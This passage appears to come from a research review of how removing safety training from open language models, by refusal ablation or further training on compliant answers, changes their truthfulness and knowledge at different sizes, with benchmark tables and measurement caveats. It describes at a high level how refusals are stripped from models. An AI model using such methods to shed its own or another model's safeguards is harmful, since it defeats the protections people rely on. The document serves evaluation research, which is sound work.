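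Spataru and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write biographies of 500 people. The average score was 0.78, and in 37 percent of the texts the split fell within the first tenth of the facts. Some texts got stuck repeating similar facts, and others gave a correct occupation followed by an invented career. The most misleading were accurate for several sentences, then added plausible details that belonged to someone else.

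The drift score measures the order of the errors, not their number. Nine true facts followed by a false one score 1, and so does one true fact followed by nine false ones. An edit could therefore make a model's biographies far less accurate without changing its drift score. Versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all scored between 0.76 and 0.78, even though the share of true facts rose from 35 percent in the smallest to 45 percent in the largest.

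The score can also be high by chance, because it uses the best split available. If ten facts alternate between true and false, splitting after the first one gives 0.78. Requiring at least three facts on each side lowers that to 0.62, and the researchers' formula includes a minimum of this kind. They also compared each text with random reorderings of its own facts and found significant drift in a little over 40 percent of the texts, a more cautious result than the average score of 0.78.

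Later work suggests that early mistakes leading to more mistakes are not the main reason longer answers are less accurate. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. About 94.5 percent of the facts were correct in 100-word answers, and 90.5 percent in 500-word answers. When the researchers put an error into the opening sentence, such as a wrong date of birth, and had the model continue, the rest of the text was 91.2 percent accurate, compared with 90.8 percent after a correct opening. They conclude that accuracy falls mainly because the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably. A model with a few billion parameters may run out sooner, but they tested only GPT-4o.

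This matters for edited models that write more than their originals. Even counting errors per claim doesn't fully correct for length, because later claims tend to be less reliable. An edited model that writes less could likewise seem more truthful. Cutting each Llama 2 biography at its split point would have raised the share of facts that were true from 45 to 82 percent, but would have kept only 42 percent of the true facts.

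Neither study included models whose safety training had been removed. A tester could ask such an edited model and its original to write 300 words on the same subjects, then compare the accuracy of the first ten facts, the next ten and so on. If the edited model is less accurate from the start, it has probably lost knowledge or become more willing to guess. If it matches the original at first and then falls behind, it drifts more than the original.

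### Scoring meaning instead of wording

"The bridge opened in 1932" and "It has carried traffic since 1932" report nearly the same thing, but a comparison of wording would treat them as very different because they share few words. Three common methods compare meaning instead, and each is prone to its own kinds of error.

The method that needs the least computing uses an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two answers can then be compared by the cosine between their lists. But "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" will probably score as very similar because only one word differs. Spataru and colleagues tried a related method. They wrote several versions of each biography and checked whether each sentence had a close match in the others. Sentences without close matches were more often wrong, but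 the correlation with accuracy was only −0.41, which accounts for about 17 percent of the variation. Similarity scores also need a baseline. If two samples from the original model have an average similarity of 0.90, a similarity of 0.89 between the original and the edited model is hardly any drift.

A fact-by-fact check splits an answer into single claims and looks each one up. It catches errors such as a wrong number of tablets, but its accuracy depends on the source it uses. Zhao and colleagues compared three automatic checkers with people's verdicts on 786 claims. A checker that used a single Wikipedia page matched their verdicts on 70 percent of the claims. It rejected a true claim about who directed a film because the page was about one of the actors. A checker that used web searches matched 84 percent of the verdicts, and the researchers' own checker, which tried Wikipedia first and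 then a search, matched 89 percent.

Even the best of these checkers makes mistakes about as often as GPT-4o did in its biographies. If a checker misjudges 10 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones, a real fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 percent will appear as a fall from 82 to 74 percent. The comparison between two models still works, but it understates the loss. These checks also miss omissions, so a model that leaves out an important warning can get a perfect score.

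A judge, either a person or another model, can notice omissions and contradictions. The judge shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, and should see each pair in both orders in case it favours whichever comes first. It helps to ask first whether the two answers make the same claims, which measures how far apart they are, and then which is better, which measures what was lost. Style can still bias the judge when the labels are hidden. If the edited model is wordier, a judge that prefers long answers will favour it.

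Using two judge models only partly guards against errors, since both can make the same mistakes. Young found that two judges agreed well on whether edited models had refused, with a kappa of 0.82, but he had no human labels to check them against. He recommends that people check a random sample of the answers on which the judges disagree (he suggests 100) and a smaller sample of those on which they agree (he suggests 50). Only the second sample can reveal mistakes that both judges make.

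## Whether smaller models lose more, and why

Suppose an edited model with 3 billion parameters loses 5 points on a test, and one with 70 billion loses 2. If different companies built the models and different people edited them, size is only one possible reason for the gap. To show that size matters, an experimenter would make the same change to models of several sizes from one family and give every version the same tests.

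Making "the same change" to models of different sizes can mean applying one procedure to all of them, or adjusting the procedure until each model has lost the same share of its refusals. The two approaches can give different answers, because a procedure that leaves a model's refusals almost intact may also do little other harm. A good experiment therefore reports how much each model still refuses and what else it lost.

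Comparing two losses also takes more questions than measuring one. If removing safety training changes 10 percent of answers at each model size, the standard error of the difference between the two losses is about √(0.2/*n*) for *n* questions. A tester would then need roughly 4,000 questions to detect a difference of 2 percentage points four times out of five, and TruthfulQA has 817.

### Llama 3 from 1 to 405 billion parameters

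Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI came close to running this experiment in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They removed safety training from Llama 3 models of five sizes, by refusal ablation and by further training on a small set of compliant answers. They tested knowledge with nearly 4,000 four-option questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They counted the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so refusals could not lower the score. A judge model also rated the quality of answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

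The knowledge column averages the three subjects, and all changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Knowledge, original | After ablation | After training | Trivia quality, original | After ablation | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 44.3% | −0.3 | −0.3 | 80% | +1 | −22 |
| 3B | 50.7% | +0.3 | 0.0 | 89% | −2 | −15 |
| 8B | 57.3% | +0.7 | 0.0 | 93% | −1 | −23 |
| 70B (version 3.1) | 68.7% | −1.0 | −1.7 | 96% | −1 | −11 |
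| 70B (version 3.3) | 68.0% | +0.3 | −0.3 | 97% | +1 | −13 |
| 405B | 73.3% | no result | +0.3 | 97% | no result | −5 |

Knowledge scores barely changed after safety removal at any model size. In its project summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, FAR.AI writes that larger models retain or improve their knowledge, but the small models did too.

For refusal ablation, this is weaker evidence than it looks. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* found that deleting the refusal direction hardly changes which letter a model chooses on questions of this kind. A test built from such questions would therefore show no difference between model sizes even if one existed.

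The trivia ratings after further training suggest that smaller models lose more. With 100 questions, the standard error of the change is at most about 6 points for the 1B model and 3 for the 405B model. Their losses differ by 17 points, more than twice the standard error of that difference, so the difference is probably real. The order among the smaller models is much less certain, and the 8B model lost as much as the 1B model.

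It's also unclear what the 1B model lost. FAR.AI describes the quality rating as independent of truthfulness, so a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. The sample answers that Dombrowski and colleagues print from the training set are short and end with questions for the user. A model that learned to answer this way could get lower ratings on trivia without knowing less. The researchers also trained the 405B model with separate software and ran it with compressed weights, so it differed in more than size.

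Dombrowski and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2.5 models and found a less consistent effect of size. Trivia quality fell by 14 points at 0.5B, 18 at 1.5B, 5 at 7B, 7 at 32B and 8 at 72B. The two smallest models lost the most, but the 7B model lost the least. It also lost 18 points less than the 8B Llama model, which is about the same as the difference in loss between the smallest and largest Llama models. The researchers adjusted the training for each model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model family.

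They also trained both families on a larger set of harmless examples, to imitate a company that weakens a model's safety training by accident.

| Model | Change in knowledge | Change in trivia quality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | +0.3 | −7 |
| Llama 3B | +0.7 | −13 |
| Llama 8B | −0.3 | −12 |
| Llama 70B (version 3.1) | −3.7 | −8 |
| Llama 70B (version 3.3) | −2.7 | −7 |
| Llama 405B | −1.0 | −8 |
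| Qwen 0.5B | +1.7 | −12 |
| Qwen 1.5B | +0.3 | −16 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.0 | −16 |
| Qwen 32B | −4.3 | −11 |
| Qwen 72B | −5.7 | −13 |

Here the larger models lost more knowledge, while trivia quality showed no clear trend with size. The biggest drop was on cybersecurity, where the 72B Qwen model fell from 63 to 54 percent. That part of the test has about 2,000 questions, so the drop is nearly six standard errors. After this training, the 7B, 32B and 72B models scored 52, 53 and 54 percent on cybersecurity, so the larger models had lost almost all of their advantage.

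The smallest models' scores had less room to fall, since guessing alone gives 25 percent and the 0.5B model started at 41 percent. But the 7B model's score started at 59 percent and didn't fall, so a low starting score can't be the only reason a model loses little.

### Truthfulness within five families

Arditi and colleagues come closer to testing the claim properly, because they used the same procedure and benchmarks on 13 models from five families. This table gives the change in points at each model size.

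| Family | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (1.8B, 7B, 14B, 72B) | −4.6, −3.7, −2.5, −1.4 | −0.1, −2.0, +0.2, −0.7 |
| Yi (6B, 34B) | −5.9, −3.5 | −0.6, −1.4 |
| Gemma (2B, 7B) | −5.4, −2.4 | −0.1, +0.1 |
| Llama 2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | −3.7, −1.4, −1.0 | −0.7, 0.0, +0.1 |
| Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | −3.4, −2.3 | −0.8, −0.1 |

In all five families, the loss on TruthfulQA shrinks with each step up in size. If size made no difference, this pattern would appear by chance about once in 1,150 tries. The seven small models lost 4.2 points on average, and the six larger ones lost 2.0. Refusals can't explain the difference, because the models didn't write answers in this version of the test.

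The edits may have disturbed the small models more. In the Qwen family, the first-token KL divergence on harmless prompts was 0.077 nats for the 1.8B model and 0.034 for the 72B model. But in the Yi and Gemma families, the larger model had the higher divergence, and the smaller one still lost more on TruthfulQA.

This is fairly good evidence that small models lose more truthfulness on popular misconceptions. It doesn't extend to general knowledge, since MMLU shows no consistent order. Arditi and colleagues edited each model only once, and several steps in the table are about a point, which is too small to mean much individually, so the evidence depends on the five families agreeing.

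### Exceptions to the pattern

Model size poorly predicts the loss when models differ in family or in how they were edited. In the July forum experiment, Llama-3.1-8B gave more false answers after the edit while Gemma-2-9B did not, and a 27B Qwen model had the largest increase of the three. The 70B Llama model in the criminal law study lost more on TruthfulQA than any small model in the table above. Abliterlitics found damage ranging from almost none to heavy among edited versions of the same 12B model, a difference that size can't explain.

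Young gave Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B the same five benchmarks after the same four kinds of edit. The mean score changed by −0.3 to +0.5 points in the 7B model and −0.8 to +0.3 in the 32B model, so the smaller model did no worse. However, the edits didn't remove refusals equally. Two of them left the 32B model refusing more than 40 percent of harmful prompts, while the 7B model refused at most 21 percent after any edit. The result is similar when only the other two edits are compared. They changed the 7B model's mean by −0.2 and +0.5 points, and the 32B model's by 0.0 and −0.8.

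In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) applied a standard edit to 24 models ranging from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They concluded that the number of refusals an edit removes depends on the model, not its size. The refusal rate fell by 38.9 points in Qwen3-8B but by only 1.4 in Qwen3-14B.

That finding is about how easily refusals disappear, not what else the model loses. A model could lose its refusals easily without losing any knowledge, or get worse at arithmetic even though most of its refusals remain. A stable benchmark score is also better evidence that removing refusals leaves other abilities intact when it comes from Qwen3-8B than from Qwen3-14B, where the edit hardly changed the refusals.

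Hadetskyi and colleagues tested knowledge with 25 questions from each MMLU subject. The largest fall was 2.8 points, in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. No other model's score changed by more than 0.6 points. DeepSeek-V3 probably did lose some knowledge. With about 1,400 questions, a fall of 2.8 points could be chance if the two runs were independent, but the other 23 models' scores changed so little that the real noise must be much smaller. These scores don't suggest that small models lose more, although edits of any kind tend to change MMLU scores less than scores on other benchmarks.

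### Do small models have less room?

A small model's activations have fewer dimensions, so it may have to use the same direction for functions that a larger model could represent separately. Deleting one direction would then damage more functions in the small model.

Simple geometry suggests that chance overlap between directions is too small to explain the losses. Activations have 2,048 dimensions in the 1B Llama model and 16,384 in the 405B model. In a space of *d* dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√*d*, which is 0.022 for the small model and 0.008 for the large one. Deleting one direction removes on average 1/*d* of the squared length of an unrelated one, which is 0.05 percent in the small model and 0.006 percent in the large one. Neither amount could plausibly lower a benchmark score by several points. If having fewer dimensions does contribute to the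 losses in small models, the directions for related functions, such as refusing and doubting, must clearly overlap in those models.

The safety and missing-knowledge directions overlapped much less in Itai and colleagues' 4B model than in Son and colleagues' 7B to 9B models. The idea predicts the opposite, that smaller models have more overlap, but the two groups' methods differed too much for the comparison to prove anything.

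*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) offers some indirect support. It reports that unedited models with better reasoning tend to be less truthful below a certain size, which differs between families. That would make sense if the two abilities competed for space. But Qwen3 models didn't show the trade-off, which the paper attributes to carefully chosen training data, so lack of space can't be the only cause. The finding also concerns ordinary scaling, and removing safety training might affect truthfulness differently.

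### Narrow margins

A small model may be less sure of its right answers, so a small drop in its truth margins is enough to change them. Suppose an edit lowers every truth margin by 0.10, so that each right answer with a margin below 0.10 becomes wrong. If those answers make up 12 percent of a small model's total and 4 percent of a large model's, the small model loses 12 points of accuracy and the large one loses 4, even though the edit lowered their margins by the same amount.

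Narrow margins can explain larger losses only if the edit pushes answers in a consistent direction. If it moves margins up and down at random, some wrong answers that were nearly right will become right and may cancel out the losses. Many answers would then change, but the score would change little.

That distinction could explain why the size pattern appears on TruthfulQA and not on MMLU. Refusal ablation seems to push models towards popular mistakes, but there is no obvious reason for it to favour wrong answers over right ones on MMLU. In the July experiment, the average margin fell less in the smaller model (8B Llama) than in the larger one (27B Qwen), but this average doesn't show how many answers were close to the boundary between right and wrong.

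A tester can easily check whether narrow margins explain the losses by recording the original margin for every question at each model size, applying the average shift found after the edit, and counting how many answers should change. If the predicted losses match the real ones, narrow margins are enough to explain them. If the small model loses much more than predicted, something else is also contributing to its losses.

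### Redundancy

A large model may have several components that do similar work, so when an edit disables one, others could take over. Young notes that later layers can compensate for a missing component, but did not measure this in the edited models. Joad and colleagues suggest something similar about models above 70 billion parameters, which is also untested.

Redundancy would protect refusals as well as abilities. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models kept more of their refusals on average than dense models, though the results overlapped considerably. They suggested that the many parallel components in these models compensate for the edit. Removing refusals from a large model may therefore take a heavier edit, which could cancel out the protection that redundancy gives its abilities. So if redundancy protects large models, they should lose less than small ones under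 the same procedure, but not necessarily when both are edited until they refuse equally rarely.

A researcher could test for redundancy directly by deleting matched random directions from models of several sizes in one family. If the smaller models also lose more from these deletions, they are more fragile in general, regardless of what the refusal direction contains.

### Forgetting during further training

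When a model trains on new material, it can get worse at things it learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have measured it in models of different sizes, with conflicting results.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that small models trained on specialised text lost up to 80 percent of the progress they had made in their original training, while larger ones kept more. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found the same tendency in models trained to translate between particular languages. A 7B Qwen2.5 model kept much more of its ability in other languages than a 0.5B one.

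Other work points the opposite way. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a study by Luo and colleagues in which larger models forgot more. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2025), models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B learned new tasks better than smaller ones but often forgot more, while the small Phi-3.5-mini learned well and forgot little. These studies measure different things, which may explain some of the conflict. A large model that starts with a higher score can lose more points than a small one and still retain more.

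Forgetting also depends on the amount of training. In the translation study, it was mostly slight after about 100,000 sentences and severe after 54 million. Safety removal can use far less material than either, so the largest losses probably don't apply to it. The FAR.AI results fit this. After training on the small set, knowledge scores hardly changed, except in the 0.5B Qwen model, which lost about 4 points. After training on the larger set, they fell most in models with 32 to 72 billion parameters.

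Forgetting may also be reversible. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* cites work by Kotha and colleagues in which further training changed which task a model inferred from its prompt, rather than erasing its abilities. The 72B Qwen model might therefore regain the 9 points it lost on cybersecurity if prompted differently, but nobody can tell from the scores whether it would.

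Forgetting applies only when safety training is removed by further training, so it can't explain the TruthfulQA pattern in Arditi and colleagues' models, which were made by refusal ablation. It is still the only one of the four explanations with direct measurements at several model sizes in these studies. The evidence for the other three is indirect.

### Other differences between small and large models

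Comparing models from different families mixes the effect of size with the effects of everything else their developers did differently. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that larger models tended to write code with more security flaws when instructions were vague, but it notes that the models also differed in architecture, training data and safety training.

The Llama 3 models that FAR.AI tested belong to one family but come from three releases, so they are not perfectly uniform. The two 70B models differ only in release, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the release matters. After the same treatment, their changes in knowledge differed by little more than 1 point and their changes in trivia quality by at most 2 points.

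Compression can create a false size effect if small models are tested in compressed form and large ones are not. In tests by Kübler and colleagues, 4-bit compression lowered an unedited 8B model's score by 1.7 points, nearly as much as the 2.2-point gap between small and large models on TruthfulQA.

The skill of the editor may also vary with model size, since far more people have the hardware to casually edit an 8B model than a 70B one. If careless edits do more damage, the small models on a public site could be more damaged on average even if small models are no more fragile. How much careless editing matters is disputed, but a study that makes its own edits at every size avoids the problem.

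### Low starting scores

Small models usually start with lower scores, which makes equal losses look unequal. In this invented example, two models each lose 4 points on a four-option test.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Score before and after | 40% to 36% | 80% to 76% |
| Loss in percentage points | 4 | 4 |
| Loss as a share of the original score | 10% | 5% |
| Loss as a share of known answers, allowing for guesses | 27% | 7% |
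| Increase in wrong answers | 7% | 20% |

In the third row, the small model's loss is twice the large one's. In the fourth, it is about four times as large, because a model that scores 40 percent on such a test knows only about 20 percent of the answers and guesses the rest. In the last row, the large model did worse because its wrong answers increased proportionally more, from 20 to 24 in every 100, while the small model's rose from 60 to 64.

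Each of these measures is valid. Someone studying what happens inside a model might care about the share of knowledge lost, and someone who relies on the large model will notice the extra errors. But a claim that small models lose more should be true on more than one measure. The TruthfulQA pattern meets that standard. In all five families, the smaller models lost more points and a larger share of their original score, and the probability they gave to false answers rose more.

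A low starting score can also hide a loss. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) measured how quickly probes stop distinguishing true statements from false ones as the wording becomes less familiar. On the original wording, the probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98 for Llama models of 3B to 70B, but only 0.59 for the 1B model, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers left out the 1B model because its score had so little room to fall that including it would have given "a false impression of robustness".

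### New answers to old refusals

Removing safety training can seem to damage a weak model when the model has only started answering questions it never knew the answers to. Suppose a small and a large model each decline 200 of 1,000 questions. After their safety training is removed, they answer all 1,000, and their answers to the other 800 don't change. The small model gets 20 of the 200 new answers right, and the large model gets 140.

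| | Small, original | Small, edited | Large, original | Large, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 400 | 420 | 700 | 840 |
| Wrong | 400 | 580 | 100 | 160 |
| Declined | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 50% | 42% | 87.5% | 84% |

The small model now gives 180 more wrong answers and the large one 60 more, though neither has lost any facts. A tester who scored each model only on the questions it answered would report a loss of 8 points for the small model and 3.5 for the large one, and might conclude that the small model's knowledge was more fragile.

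The figure of 20 in 200 is plausible. When Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B to answer 30 questions it had declined, the model got about two right. A larger model might also decline mainly questions it can't answer, which would make the gap smaller than in the example.

The small model's users are still worse off, because it now gives false answers to 180 questions it used to decline. But they have lost only the model's willingness to say that it doesn't know. On the 800 questions that each original model answered, the small model scores 50 percent and the larger one 87.5 percent, both before and after the edit. All the new errors are among the 200 questions that each original declined.
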